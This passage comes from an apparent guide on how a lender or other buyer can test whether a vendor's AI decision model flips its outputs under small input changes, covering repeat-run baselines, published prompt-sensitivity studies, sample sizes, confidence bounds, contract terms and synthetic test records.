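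Flips in different fields have different consequences. Every applicant writes a different job description, so a model that reacts to the wording may treat two people with the same job differently. The instruction is the same for everyone and changes only when the lender or the vendor edits it. If its wording causes a flip, the buyer should repeat its tests after every edit, but the flip is no reason to treat one applicant as a doubtful case.

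Most published experiments vary the instruction or a whole exam question. They show how much wording can matter, but a lender that wants to know whether the wording of job descriptions affects its model's predictions will have to test reworded descriptions.

### Repeating identical inputs first

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the lender sends an application once in its original wording and once reworded, it cannot tell whether a different decision came from the wording or from chance. It therefore has to measure first how often decisions differ when the prompts are identical. Suppose it sends 1,000 applications twice without changes, and the decision differs for 4 per cent of them. If 11 per cent differ between the first run and a run on reworded applications, about 7 percentage points are due to the wording.

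The subtraction is approximate, because a random change sometimes cancels a change caused by the wording. If the two are independent and only two decisions are possible, the share w of decisions that the wording changes satisfies

0.11 = w × (1 − 0.04) + (1 − w) × 0.04,

which gives 7.6 per cent. The lender must also treat both comparisons alike. If it used the majority of five runs for one and single runs for the other, chance would affect them to different degrees. With 1,000 applications, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. With 100 it is about 3.7, and the lender could barely distinguish the 7 points from chance.

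Many models have a temperature setting that controls randomness. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. The buyer should test the setting it will use. Products that are not chat models need the same check, since when the auditors submitted identical résumés to Humantic AI back to back, the scores for a few people changed slightly.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured this kind of variation in 12 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2. They asked each model to choose between two medically reasonable recommendations in 50 clinical dilemmas, repeating each dilemma ten times. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82 per cent of the dilemmas. If a model gives one answer eight times in ten, two runs of the same prompt will differ about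 a third of the time. A tester who had reworded the second prompt could easily mistake the difference for an effect of the rewording. The team showed the two recommendations in random order, so the order may account for some of the variation.

Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline for larger changes. *Framing Matters* (2026) uses them to separate the effect of how a prompt presents a situation from the effect of its exact words. Across six model families, telling the story in value-laden terms produced a flip rate 21 points higher than paraphrasing did. More vivid narration produced almost the same flip rate as paraphrasing, so a tester who measured only the vivid versions would have mistaken ordinary instability for an effect of vividness.

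### Comparing free-text answers

A language model may answer "approve" one time and "I would grant this loan" the next. A program that looks for exact text matches would record a flip, although the decision is the same. Requiring a one-word answer makes comparison easy, but it can change the decision because the model no longer writes out its reasoning first. Chandak and colleagues instead let the models answer freely and used a second language model to extract the decision. The extracted decision matched a human reader's in all 50 answers they checked. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6 per cent, so a buyer expecting a flip rate of a few per cent should check more than 50 answers.

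If the output is a longer text with no single decision, the tester can ask another model whether two answers mean the same or which is better, but this judge may be unstable too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two equivalent sets of judging instructions. The majority preference was the same under both sets for 8 of 10 questions with the first model and 7 of 10 with the second. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, but the buyer should still settle the judge's instructions before the test and show it some pairs twice to see how often its verdict changes.

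A third option is to check specific properties of the output. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) did this for a system that translates code into Java from COBOL, an old programming language still common in banks and insurers. They took about 20 passages of code and made about nine altered versions of each, using changes that don't affect what the program does, such as adding spaces, breaking lines differently or renaming variables. They then ran 12 yes-or-no checks on each translation, such as whether it compiled and whether a language model rated it at least 5 out of 7.

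The rate of change here is the share of a passage's altered versions for which at least one check gives a different result, averaged over all passages. It was about 29 per cent. Renaming variables had the largest effect, especially when the new names were gibberish.

The figure depends on the number of checks. If each of 12 checks changed independently 3 per cent of the time, at least one would change in 31 per cent of versions, so a buyer should also look at the results for each check. The language model's rating was one of the two checks that changed most, so some of the apparent instability may come from the model doing the rating. The figure also includes the variation between identical runs. A change can be an improvement, and one alteration mostly turned translations that a Java program could not read into ones that it could. For checks that return a number, Ackerman and colleagues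 suggest counting only changes above a threshold, which is the second of the three expectations.

### Whether prompt sensitivity is an artefact

Many researchers have reported that language models' test scores vary greatly with the wording of the prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this variation comes from crude ways of marking the answers. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 versions of the instructions. The usual way to mark a multiple-choice question is to take the option the model gives the highest probability, without reading what the model would have written. Under that marking, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25 to 90 per cent on a science test, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model checked the written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half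 a point. The ranking of the four open models on this test also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A judge was not always necessary. On a mathematics test, a set of rules that recognised equivalent formulas gave results as steady as the judge's. A buyer who compares answers with a careless program may therefore get a flip rate that reflects the program's errors more than the model's instability.

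The argument is weaker for individual decisions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test, which removes the problem of crude matching. For 73 per cent of questions, the model was right under all 12 versions or wrong under all of them. They consider this high, but for the other 27 per cent the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48 per cent. Twelve versions give a model many chances to change its answer, so these figures overstate the effect of a single rewording. With the 27 per cent figure, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question produce one right and one wrong answer is between about 4.5 and 15 per cent, depending on how the versions split.

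Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern with 13 models and four tests of factual and mathematical questions. When they paraphrased the questions, average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but in the worst case 23 per cent of questions received a different mark. Accuracy moved less because answers that became right largely offset those that became wrong. On one test, the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rose by half a point even though 16 per cent of its marks changed. The researchers treated answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same, so crude matching is less likely to explain the changed marks.

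The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that averages were fairly steady once the answers were marked properly, and that many individual answers were not steady. A company choosing between models for general use may care mostly about the average, but the lender decides on one applicant at a time, so the steadiness of each answer matters to it.

### Spread across instructions

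In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's average accuracy changes with its system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before each user's question. They tested 13 models on the same questions from three multiple-choice tests under each of ten ordinary instructions, such as to be concise, verify the answer or return only the letter of an option. The standard deviation of the average score across the ten instructions ranged from 0.63 points for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 2.63 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

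Flash-Lite has a more serious problem that its average doesn't show. On one of the three tests, it scored between 71 and 77 per cent under eight of the instructions but only 51 and 45 under the other two. The instruction that produced the 45 also produced the model's best scores on the other two tests. The model may have given worse answers on that one test, or the fixed rule that Song and colleagues used to extract answers may have missed some that came in an unexpected form, as Hua and colleagues would suspect. A buyer who sees such a drop should read a few dozen of the answers before drawing a conclusion.

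The smallest spreads may be mostly chance, and the team reports no repeated runs that would help check this. The scores are whole numbers, so each test probably had 100 questions, for 300 in all. If a model had an even chance of getting each of 30 of those questions right, its average score would vary by about 0.9 points between identical runs, which is more than the whole spread for Seed 1.6 Flash.

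CreditAudit converts the spreads into relative grades from AAA to BBB, with the steadiest quarter of the models receiving AAA. A vendor could improve its grade by choosing less stable competitors for the comparison, without changing its model. The measure also requires labels, but a buyer without them can use the same ten-instruction design to count flips on its own records.

### Evidence on current models

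The models in the last three papers date from 2025 or earlier. Evidence on newer models is mixed and depends on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded questions about what a model would deal with first in a situation. Two other models compared each rewording with the original, and the test used only the 262 that both accepted. Four models answered each of these four times, and none showed a statistically reliable shift in its average choices. As the earlier results show, a steady average doesn't rule out flips on single questions.

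*AlienBench* (2026) found much larger effects on an open-ended creative task, which it scores by how far the output departs from familiar structures. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher under four of the six wordings and Astra under the other two, so a test with only one wording could have favored either model. Each rewording had only ten responses per model, so chance explains some of the spread. A creative task also allows far more varied outputs than a decision to approve or refuse a loan.

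Neither result gives a flip rate for decisions like the lender's. A buyer of a product built on one of these models has to measure the rate itself, and measure it again when the vendor replaces the model.

### Who decides that two inputs are equivalent

The main objection to this approach is that its results are only as reliable as the judgement that two inputs mean the same. Some equivalences are certain, such as a unit conversion or a change to spaces that COBOL ignores. Diagnosis codes are less certain, because one code in the older system may correspond to several in the newer one. Paraphrases are the least certain. Faghih and colleagues passed theirs through two automatic checks and then asked people to judge about 1,250 pairs. The people agreed with the checks 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so a few per cent of the pairs may have differed in meaning. If the lender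 finds that wording accounts for 7 points of its flips, it should read the flipped pairs and remove any whose meaning changed.

People can also disagree about whether a difference in wording should matter. Renaming a variable in a COBOL program from "customer-balance" to a random string doesn't change what the program does, but it removes a clue that a human translator would use, so Ackerman and colleagues expected the system to do worse with gibberish names. Applicants who describe their jobs in a certain style might also repay their loans more often, and a model that used style could then predict better than one that ignored it. A lender that treats descriptions that differ only in style as equivalent is deciding that style should not count. That may be a sound decision, but it is a policy decision, so the lender should make it before seeing which applicants it affects.

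Another objection is that a list of equivalent changes doesn't show how often each occurs. The 29 per cent for COBOL depends on the team's mix of alterations, which did not reflect how often programmers write code in each way. The buyer can borrow from the third approach to address this. If its records show that 30 per cent of résumés arrive as Word files and 70 per cent as PDFs, it can weight the results in those proportions. The list will also be incomplete, since nobody would have thought to include an email address that retrieves another person's profile.

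A buyer who knows about these flips can easily prevent some of them. Ackerman and colleagues suggest standardising capital letters and spaces and removing empty lines before the code reaches the translator, though they caution that a programmer's line breaks can carry information. An employer could likewise convert every résumé to plain text, so that all applicants are scored from the same format. But if Crystal gives someone a steadiness score of 30 from the text and 60 from the PDF, the employer still doesn't know which score is more accurate.

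## Running the test on a small set of the buyer's own records

A buyer can apply any of the four approaches to a few dozen of its own records, but a sample that small supports only modest conclusions about the rest of its cases. The procedure is much the same for each approach. The buyer gets access and permission, locks the model version, draws the records, writes down the perturbations and the pass mark, runs the test, calculates how uncertain the results are, reaches a verdict, and repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

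Suppose the lender is considering a vendor's model without knowing its formula. It plans to test 40 past applications with 50 perturbed copies of each, which takes 2,040 queries including the originals.

### Access and permission

The lender should ask for test access before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. It needs a large enough query allowance, terms that do not forbid testing, and an environment separate from live decisions. Otherwise, 50 copies of one application could enter the vendor's system as 50 real ones. The lender must also check that it can legally send its applicants' data to the vendor. It can replace names and account numbers with invented ones if it uses the same replacements in the original and all its copies.

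US federal agencies now have to secure much of this in their contracts. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to test the AI systems that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time. The agency must run its own evaluations on data it has defined itself. These data should be as similar as possible to the data the system handles in actual use, and the vendor should not have access to them.

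The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from 30 September 2025 onward. They exempt national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. Vought doesn't specify a measure of stability or a sample size, so an agency has to make the choices described below.

A buyer can't easily keep its data from a vendor that hosts the model, because every query passes through the vendor's servers. Vought tells agencies to consider testing on their own networks. A buyer that has to use the vendor's servers can withhold the records until the test begins and limit by contract what the vendor may do with them.

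The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, has written limits of this kind for large language models. Contractors may not train models on government data, sell it or use it for advertising, and they must encrypt transmissions and keep audit logs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the same terms let the government run automated assessments of a model's bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, which could include stability. The terms take effect on 19 October 2026, but contracting officers can already use them.

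Vought also allows the vendor to run the tests in some cases, if the agency monitors them closely and, where feasible, gets results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. A private buyer can ask for the same, and should request the output for every record and every copy, because it could not check how the vendor counted flips from a summary figure alone.

Private buyers have few public examples to copy. Vought ordered a shared collection of contract clauses and other purchasing tools, but only executive agencies can use it. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing work well.

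The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act doesn't require that organisation to test the system on its own records before buying it, so a European buyer that wants such a test should write it into the contract.

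A buyer without technical staff can pay someone else to do the testing. *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab*, a company's description of its own product on the UK government's website, presents a tool that compares vendors' AI products on a customer's data before purchase. The tool, first built for medical imaging, can add noise, contrast changes and artefacts to the customer's images, and it needs neither the developer's training data nor access to the model's internals. Aival says the analysis is most useful on representative data, preferably the customer's own, and that vendors must be willing to provide results on those data before the sale. It has found them willing when the customer asks. The description does not include the number of images in a typical test or how the reports treat uncertainty, so a customer should ask about both.

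### Fixing the model version

The lender records the version number, the date and any settings such as temperature, and asks the vendor to change nothing until the test is over. To check this, it sends the same few unaltered records at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the model normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, a different answer for any of these records probably means the vendor has changed something. The lender also sends the perturbed copies in random order, so that a change halfway through affects all the records alike.

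The version number should cover the hardware and numerical precision as well as the trained model. According to the draft third part of ISO/IEC's standard, on statistical methods, a neural network's robustness can change when either of these changes. Vendors may move a model to different hardware or lower its precision to save money, without retraining it.

### Choosing the records

The 40 records should be a random sample of the cases the lender wants to draw conclusions about, such as all applications from the past three months. Numbering the applications and letting a program choose is safer than having staff pick them by hand, because staff would probably pick cases they remembered, which are rarely typical. If one person applied several times, the lender should keep only one of those applications, because near-duplicates add little information. It should also leave out any records it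 gave the vendor for training, since the ISO/IEC draft recommends keeping test data independent of training data where practicable.

The draft describes three types of dataset for robustness tests:

- A common dataset is a collection of records similar to those the system will receive in use. The tester applies automatic changes to them, as the lender plans to do.
- Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test. An application before and after a clerk corrected the income would be such a pair.
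- Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate sets, one collected under normal conditions and one under abnormal conditions. They can differ in size and source. For the lender, one set might contain applications typed in by applicants and the other applications scanned from paper.

If the lender kept both the original and corrected versions of every corrected application, it could run each pair through the model and count how often the prediction flips. This doesn't require labels, whereas comparing two separate sets of records usually does, because it means comparing how often the model is right on each. The pairs also contain real errors, so the lender doesn't need a perturbation distribution, as it would to make artificial copies. But clerks may correct mainly the applications that look odd, so the flip rate among the pairs may not apply to other applications.

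A contract should not cite the draft as an international standard. ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June 2026, after voting had closed, and its wording may change before publication. It also covers only neural networks, though its advice on datasets does not depend on the type of model.

### Setting the perturbations and the pass mark

Before it sends any queries, the lender should write down the perturbations, the number of copies, when a record counts as unstable, how many unstable records it will accept, and what it will do in each case. It should base the perturbations on its own measured errors where it has them. The ISO/IEC draft says testers should also try meaningful combinations of perturbations, as well as each one separately.

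Choosing the rules afterwards would let either side pick a favourable figure. Suppose ten of the 40 applications flipped in one of their 50 copies and the other 30 never flipped. The flip rate is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the lender counts a record as unstable when any copy flips, 25 per cent of the records are unstable. If more than 5 per cent of a record's copies must flip, 0 per cent are. All three figures are correct, and a vendor would naturally quote one of the lower two.

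The rule "any copy flips" also makes the same model look worse when more copies are tested. A record with a flip probability of 1 per cent has a 39 per cent chance of at least one flip in 50 copies and an 87 per cent chance in 200. The lender therefore adopts the 5 per cent rule, under which a record counts as unstable if at least three of its 50 copies flip.

The lender also needs a limit for the share of unstable records. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to set such thresholds beforehand and to base them on the task, the use case and accepted good practice, but it gives no numbers. One way is to base the limit on how many doubtful cases the lender can handle. If it receives 10,000 applications a year and its staff can review 1,000, it might accept a model that is unstable on fewer than 10 per cent of records. It should also decide how to count copies for which the model returns no answer.

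### Copies and records

The number of copies limits what the lender can learn about one prediction. An applicant with a flip probability of 8.3 per cent, like the one under the lending formula, should count as unstable. But with 50 copies, there is about a 20 per cent chance of seeing two flips or fewer, in which case the lender would count the application as stable. With 200 copies, the chance of wrongly counting it as stable falls to about 5 per cent. A lender that wants to send individual applications to a human based on the test therefore needs far more than 50 copies of each.

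The number of records limits what the lender can learn about its other applications, and making more copies of each record adds little. Copies of one record tend to give the same result because they all start from that record. The within-record correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if every record has the same flip probability and 1 if each record either always flips or never flips. If nine records in ten never flip and the tenth flips half the time, ρ is about 0.47.

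For n records with m copies each, the number of independent results that would be equally informative is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 40 records, 50 copies of each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of independent results is 2,000 / 25.5, or about 78. If 5 per cent of the copies flip, the standard error of the flip rate is 2.5 percentage points, about five times the figure for 2,000 independent results. Even with 1,000 copies of each record, the 40,000 results would be equivalent to only about 80 independent ones. The lender would do much better to test 80 records with 25 copies each, which also takes 2,000 perturbed queries but is equivalent to about 154 independent results.

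The lender can use the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated sampling, to calculate an interval for the flip rate without estimating ρ. A program draws 40 records at random from the 40 it tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all 50 results for each record it draws. It calculates the flip rate, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these rates form the interval. The program has to resample whole records because resampling the 2,000 results one by one would treat them as independent. With a ρ of 0.5, the interval would then be about a fifth of the proper width.

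The bootstrap fails when flips are rare. If no copy flipped, every resample also gives a flip rate of 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. If only two of the 40 records ever flipped, 13 per cent of the resamples contain neither. For small samples, counting unstable records and calculating an exact interval is safer.

### What a clean result leaves possible

Suppose none of the 40 records is unstable. If 7.2 per cent of all the lender's applications were unstable, a random sample of 40 would contain none of them 5 per cent of the time, because 0.928⁴⁰ is about 0.05. With any higher share, a clean sample would be rarer still. The lender can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below 7.2 per cent. This is a one-sided bound, since it limits the share only from above. For a clean sample of n records, the formula is

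1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3 / n once n is above 30 or so.

The next table gives the number of records the lender needs to test to show, with the same confidence, that the share of unstable records is below a chosen limit.

| Limit | No unstable record found | One found | Two found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers do not depend on how many applications the lender receives, unless the sample is a large share of them. A pass covers only the perturbations the lender tried.

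Some commercial software uses a much smaller sample. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) describes a test for language models that changes punctuation and capital letters, adds typing errors and paraphrases the input, then checks whether the meaning of the response changes. It samples five records by default. If none of the five is unstable, up to 45 per cent of the buyer's cases could still be unstable. If one is, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.5 to 72 per cent. Making several altered versions of each record doesn't solve the problem. Five records with eight versions each give 40 results, but these are worth only about nine independent ones if ρ is 0.5.

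Five records may be enough to see whether the software works, and each extra query to a language model costs money. The user can set a larger sample, and should do so before basing a purchase on the score.

IBM's documentation is also inconsistent about what the score means. The printed formula divides the number of perturbations that changed the response by the total number of perturbations, so a perfectly stable model would score 0. But the explanation below the formula describes a score close to 1 as robust. The software may report one minus the printed fraction. A user can check by running the test on a system that always gives the same answer.

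### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Suppose two of the 40 records are unstable. The measured share is 5 per cent, half the lender's limit, so the model would pass under the ISO/IEC draft, which counts a system as robust if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. That rule does not allow for chance, and the exact 95 per cent interval for two in 40 runs from about 0.6 to 17 per cent, so the true share could easily be above 10 per cent. With 40 records, a model with a true share of 10 per cent would pass 42 per cent of the time, and one with a true share of 15 per cent would pass 13 per cent.

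A safer rule has three possible verdicts. The model passes if the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is below the limit, and it fails if the corresponding lower bound is above the limit. Anything else is inconclusive. For a limit of 10 per cent, the numbers of unstable records work out as follows:

| Records tested | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Chance that a model with 5% unstable records passes |
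|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 to 7 | 8 or more | 13% |
| 100 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more | 44% |
| 200 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 27 | 28 or more | about 80% |

With 40 records, the test can identify a very stable or very unstable model, but not much in between. A model with half the permitted share of unstable records will usually get an inconclusive result, and the vendor could fairly complain about that. The lender and the vendor should therefore agree before the test on what an inconclusive result means. The lender might refuse to buy without a pass, or buy the model and send more applications to human reviewers until it has tested further.

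The lender should not keep adding records until the model passes. Suppose it tests 29 records, extends the sample to 46 if it finds an unstable one, and then to 61 if it finds another, using the numbers in the earlier table each time. A model that is truly unstable on 10 per cent of records would then pass 9 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as with the first sample alone. If the lender wants a second look at the data, it can plan for one in advance and allow a 2.5 per cent risk of wrongly passing the model at each look. To pass at the first look, the model then needs 36 records with none unstable, instead of 29.

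### Testing more records near the decision threshold

In a random sample, most applications may be so far from the decision threshold that ordinary errors cannot change the outcome. A lender that receives scores can use more of its queries on the close cases. It sorts last year's applications by margin, samples more heavily from those with small margins, and corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall share.

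Suppose the lender puts the 1,000 applications with the smallest margins in a "near" group and the other 9,000 in a "far" group, and tests 50 from each. Twenty of the near records are unstable and none of the far ones are. The raw share of 20 per cent greatly overstates the problem, because each near record represents 20 applications and each far record represents 180. The estimated number of unstable applications is 20 × 20 = 400, or 4 per cent of the total.

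The gain in precision can be large. If the true shares are 40 per cent in the near group and 0.5 per cent in the far group, this design estimates the overall share with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 330 records to reach the same standard error.

However, oversampling can make a strict guarantee harder to get. None of the 50 far records was unstable, but up to 5.8 per cent of the far group could still be, and that group contains nine-tenths of all applications. If the lender combines a separate bound for each group, it can show only that the overall unstable share is below about 12 per cent. A simple random sample of 100 with four unstable records would give a bound of about 9 per cent and pass. A lender that needs to show the share is below a limit should test enough far records to support that claim, or take a simple random sample.

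A large margin also does not guarantee stability. A tree with a single income cutoff gives everyone above the cutoff the same score, so sorting by score does not separate the fragile approvals from the safe ones. Only the far group protects against this problem, so the lender should never leave it out. If the vendor returns only decisions, the lender can oversample applications that its own staff considered borderline and apply the same correction.

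### Testing many attributes

If the lender perturbs 23 attributes one at a time, some results may look bad by chance. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each attribute, and independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 69 per cent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, giving each attribute a risk of 0.05 / 23, or about 0.2 per cent. With 40 records and a limit of 10 per cent, an attribute would then fail only if changing it made at least 11 records unstable, rather than eight. The correction also works when the results are not independent, which matters here because the lender uses the same 40 records for every attribute.

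The lender may need the correction for some claims about a pass, but not if the model passes only when all 23 attributes pass. Any attribute that is truly over the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test, and adding other tests cannot make it easier for the model to pass. However, requiring all 23 passes makes it harder for a good model to pass.

The lender needs the correction if it wants to publish a bound for each attribute and be 95 per cent confident that all of them hold. The correction raises the bound for an attribute with no unstable record in 40 from 7.2 to 14.2 per cent. To show that an attribute's rate of unstable records is below 10 per cent, the lender would need 59 records with none unstable, instead of 29.

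A lender that cannot test that many can choose a few attributes in advance, such as income and the debt ratio, and judge the model only on those. It can still look at the other 21 to decide what to test next time, but it should draw a new sample before reporting any of them as a fault.

### Repeating the test after an update

A result applies only to the version that the lender tested. When the vendor releases a new version, the lender should run the same records and altered copies through it, so that differences between samples don't affect the comparison. The lender should also compare the two versions' decisions on the unaltered records, because an update can change many decisions even if all of them remain stable under small errors.

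Forty records can reveal only a large change. Suppose two records were unstable under the old version and six are under the new one, because five became unstable and one became stable. If the update were equally likely to change a record in either direction, a split at least that uneven would still occur 22 per cent of the time. If six records had become unstable and none had become stable, the evidence of a change would be better, since a split that uneven would occur only 3 per cent of the time.

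Repeated use also makes the old records less trustworthy as a test. The vendor may have seen them in its logs and adjusted the model to handle them, deliberately or not. The lender can keep the old records for the comparison and draw fresh ones to judge the model. Fresh records also reflect any change in who applies for loans. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to collect representative data regularly while a system is in use, apply the thresholds they set at the start, and test more often where the risk is higher.

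The lender can do this only if it learns about the update. Vought asks agencies to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. He also encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the previous version if the new one fails. According to FedScoop, the GSA's terms require contractors to report within seven days any material change that significantly increases a language model's bias, weakens its safeguards, or makes its outputs worse or less truthful.

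That duty could miss the updates that matter most for stability, because the vendor may see nothing to report if a new version is right as often as the old one but changes its answer more readily when an applicant rewords a job description. The lender's contract should require notice of every change to the model, its instructions or the steps that prepare its inputs, and give the lender enough time to run the test on the new version before it goes live.

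## Whether synthetic records can stand in for the buyer's data

A buyer that cannot send its own records to a vendor can still test the model on synthetic records made to resemble them. If the decision flips on a synthetic record that could occur in practice, the buyer has found a real weakness. Measuring how often decisions flip is harder, because the synthetic records must then lie as close to the decision threshold as the real ones do.

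Privacy is the usual reason for using synthetic records. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside auditor who can query a bank's loan model but gets none of the bank's records, because privacy rules often prevent the bank from releasing them. Before it signs a contract, the lender may likewise have no agreement that lets it send applicants' data to the vendor, but it can send synthetic records as soon as it has trial access. It can also invent as many unusual cases as it likes, whereas a random sample of 40 applications might include nobody under 21.

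Synthetic records are not automatically anonymous. A program fitted to the records of a few real applicants may reproduce some of those records almost exactly, so *FEST* (2025), a framework for evaluating synthetic tables, includes measures of both privacy risk and usefulness.

### Four ways to make them

The simplest way to create synthetic records is to ask experts to write profiles. A loan officer might describe a 19-year-old with a high income and no credit history, or a retired couple with a large mortgage. The attributes fit together because someone who knows the business chose them, but the profiles don't show how common such applicants are. Experts also tend to remember difficult cases, so their profiles may lie closer to the approval threshold than ordinary applications.

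Another way to make synthetic records is to sample each attribute independently. A program picks an income from one real application, a debt ratio from another and an account age from a third. This preserves the distribution of each attribute but loses all relationships between attributes. Ramineni and colleagues tried it on Adult, a set of 45,222 American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A classifier trained to tell the synthetic records from real ones was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

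A generative model estimates how all the attributes vary together and draws new records from that estimate. CTGAN, a common one for tables, trains two neural networks against each other, one to make records and the other to distinguish them from real ones. On Adult, the classifier picked out CTGAN's records 66 per cent of the time. In principle, a generative model preserves both the individual distributions and the relationships, but it needs enough data to estimate them. With 40 records, each estimated correlation between two attributes has a standard error of about 0.16.

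The buyer can also alter real records and then perturb the altered records as usual. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of altering them. One adds random noise to the numbers and swaps categories at random. The other moves a record part of the way towards a typical record from a neighbouring group. Suppose the lender's applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt ratio of 0.1, and the typical record has an income of 0.3 and a debt ratio of 0.2. Moving the applicant 30 per cent of the way gives a new record with an income of 0.44 and a debt ratio of 0.13. In the paper's illustration, which uses points on a rolled-up sheet, even slight noise pushed points off the sheet, while the second method kept them on it.

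Altered records keep most of the relationships in the originals, but they also keep most of the personal data. Like extra copies, they add little independent information. Vascotto and colleagues were testing whether explanations stay the same, so they discarded every altered record that received a different prediction. A buyer who borrows their procedure for a stability test has to keep those records, because they show the flips the buyer wants to count.

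### What a stability test needs from synthetic records

An accuracy test needs a label for every record, so whoever makes up an applicant must also make up whether that applicant repaid. If the invented labels are wrong for 10 per cent of the records, a perfect model will appear to make errors on 10 per cent of them. A stability test needs no labels, so it avoids this problem.

It still needs the right share of records near the decision threshold, because those are the ones that flip. Suppose 30 per cent of perturbations flip the decision for records near the threshold and none do elsewhere. If 10 per cent of the lender's real applications lie near the threshold, the flip rate is

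0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 0% = 3%.

If only 3 per cent of the synthetic applications lie where the flip rate is 30 per cent, the test gives an overall flip rate of 0.03 × 30% = 0.9%. A lender that accepts flip rates of up to 2 per cent would wrongly pass the model. Making more synthetic records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

A lender that knows the true share can correct the result by giving the near group a weight of 10 per cent, which brings the rate back to 3 per cent. The correction works only if the synthetic records near the threshold flip as often as the real ones there. Several narrow bands are safer than one wide band, because the flip probability changes quickly with the margin. Under the lending formula, with independent errors, that probability is 8.3 per cent for a score of 0.28 and 40 per cent for 0.05.

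Independent sampling can get the share of flipped decisions wrong even when every attribute has the right distribution. Suppose the attributes follow bell curves and the threshold is the average score. If applicants with higher incomes tend to have lower debt ratios, with a correlation of −0.5, the two attributes push scores in the same direction and spread them out. The lender's usual errors then flip 3.6 per cent of decisions. Independent sampling removes the correlation, which brings the scores closer together and raises the flip rate to 4.3 per cent. If the real correlation were +0.5, the true flip rate would be 5.8 per cent, and the synthetic records would understate it. These correlations are between attributes across applicants, whereas the earlier ones were between errors within one record.

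The share of records near the threshold also depends on the model. Two vendors' models can give the same applicant very different margins, so synthetic records that work for testing one may give the lender misleading results for the other.

### Records that could never occur

Some synthetic records contain values that cannot all be true. For example, an applicant might have an income of £36,000, yearly debt payments of £9,000 and a debt ratio of 0.25. If a program lowers the income to £30,000 without changing the other two values, the record becomes impossible, because the ratio should now be 0.30. Sampling each attribute independently often produces such contradictions. Moving a record towards a neighbour can produce them too, since the average of two applicants' debt ratios usually differs from the ratio of their average debt payments to their average income.

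A model's behaviour on impossible records may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones, because nothing in its training required it to handle impossible records sensibly. Suppose one model refuses anyone whose recorded debt ratio is above 0.28, while another ignores the recorded ratio, divides debts by income itself and applies the same limit. The two models agree on every consistent record. If an impossible record has a recorded ratio within the limit but debts and income that give a ratio above it, the first model approves and the second refuses. A tester would find a flip in the second model and none in the first, although both would give any real applicant the same decision.

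Impossible records can also hide flips. In the lending example, suppose every fall of 0.2 in income raises the debt ratio by 0.1. An error that lowers the applicant's income by 0.25 then raises the debt ratio by 0.125, and z falls from 0.28 to −0.07, so the model refuses the loan. A tester who lowers only the income gets a z of 0.08 and reports that the approval is stable.

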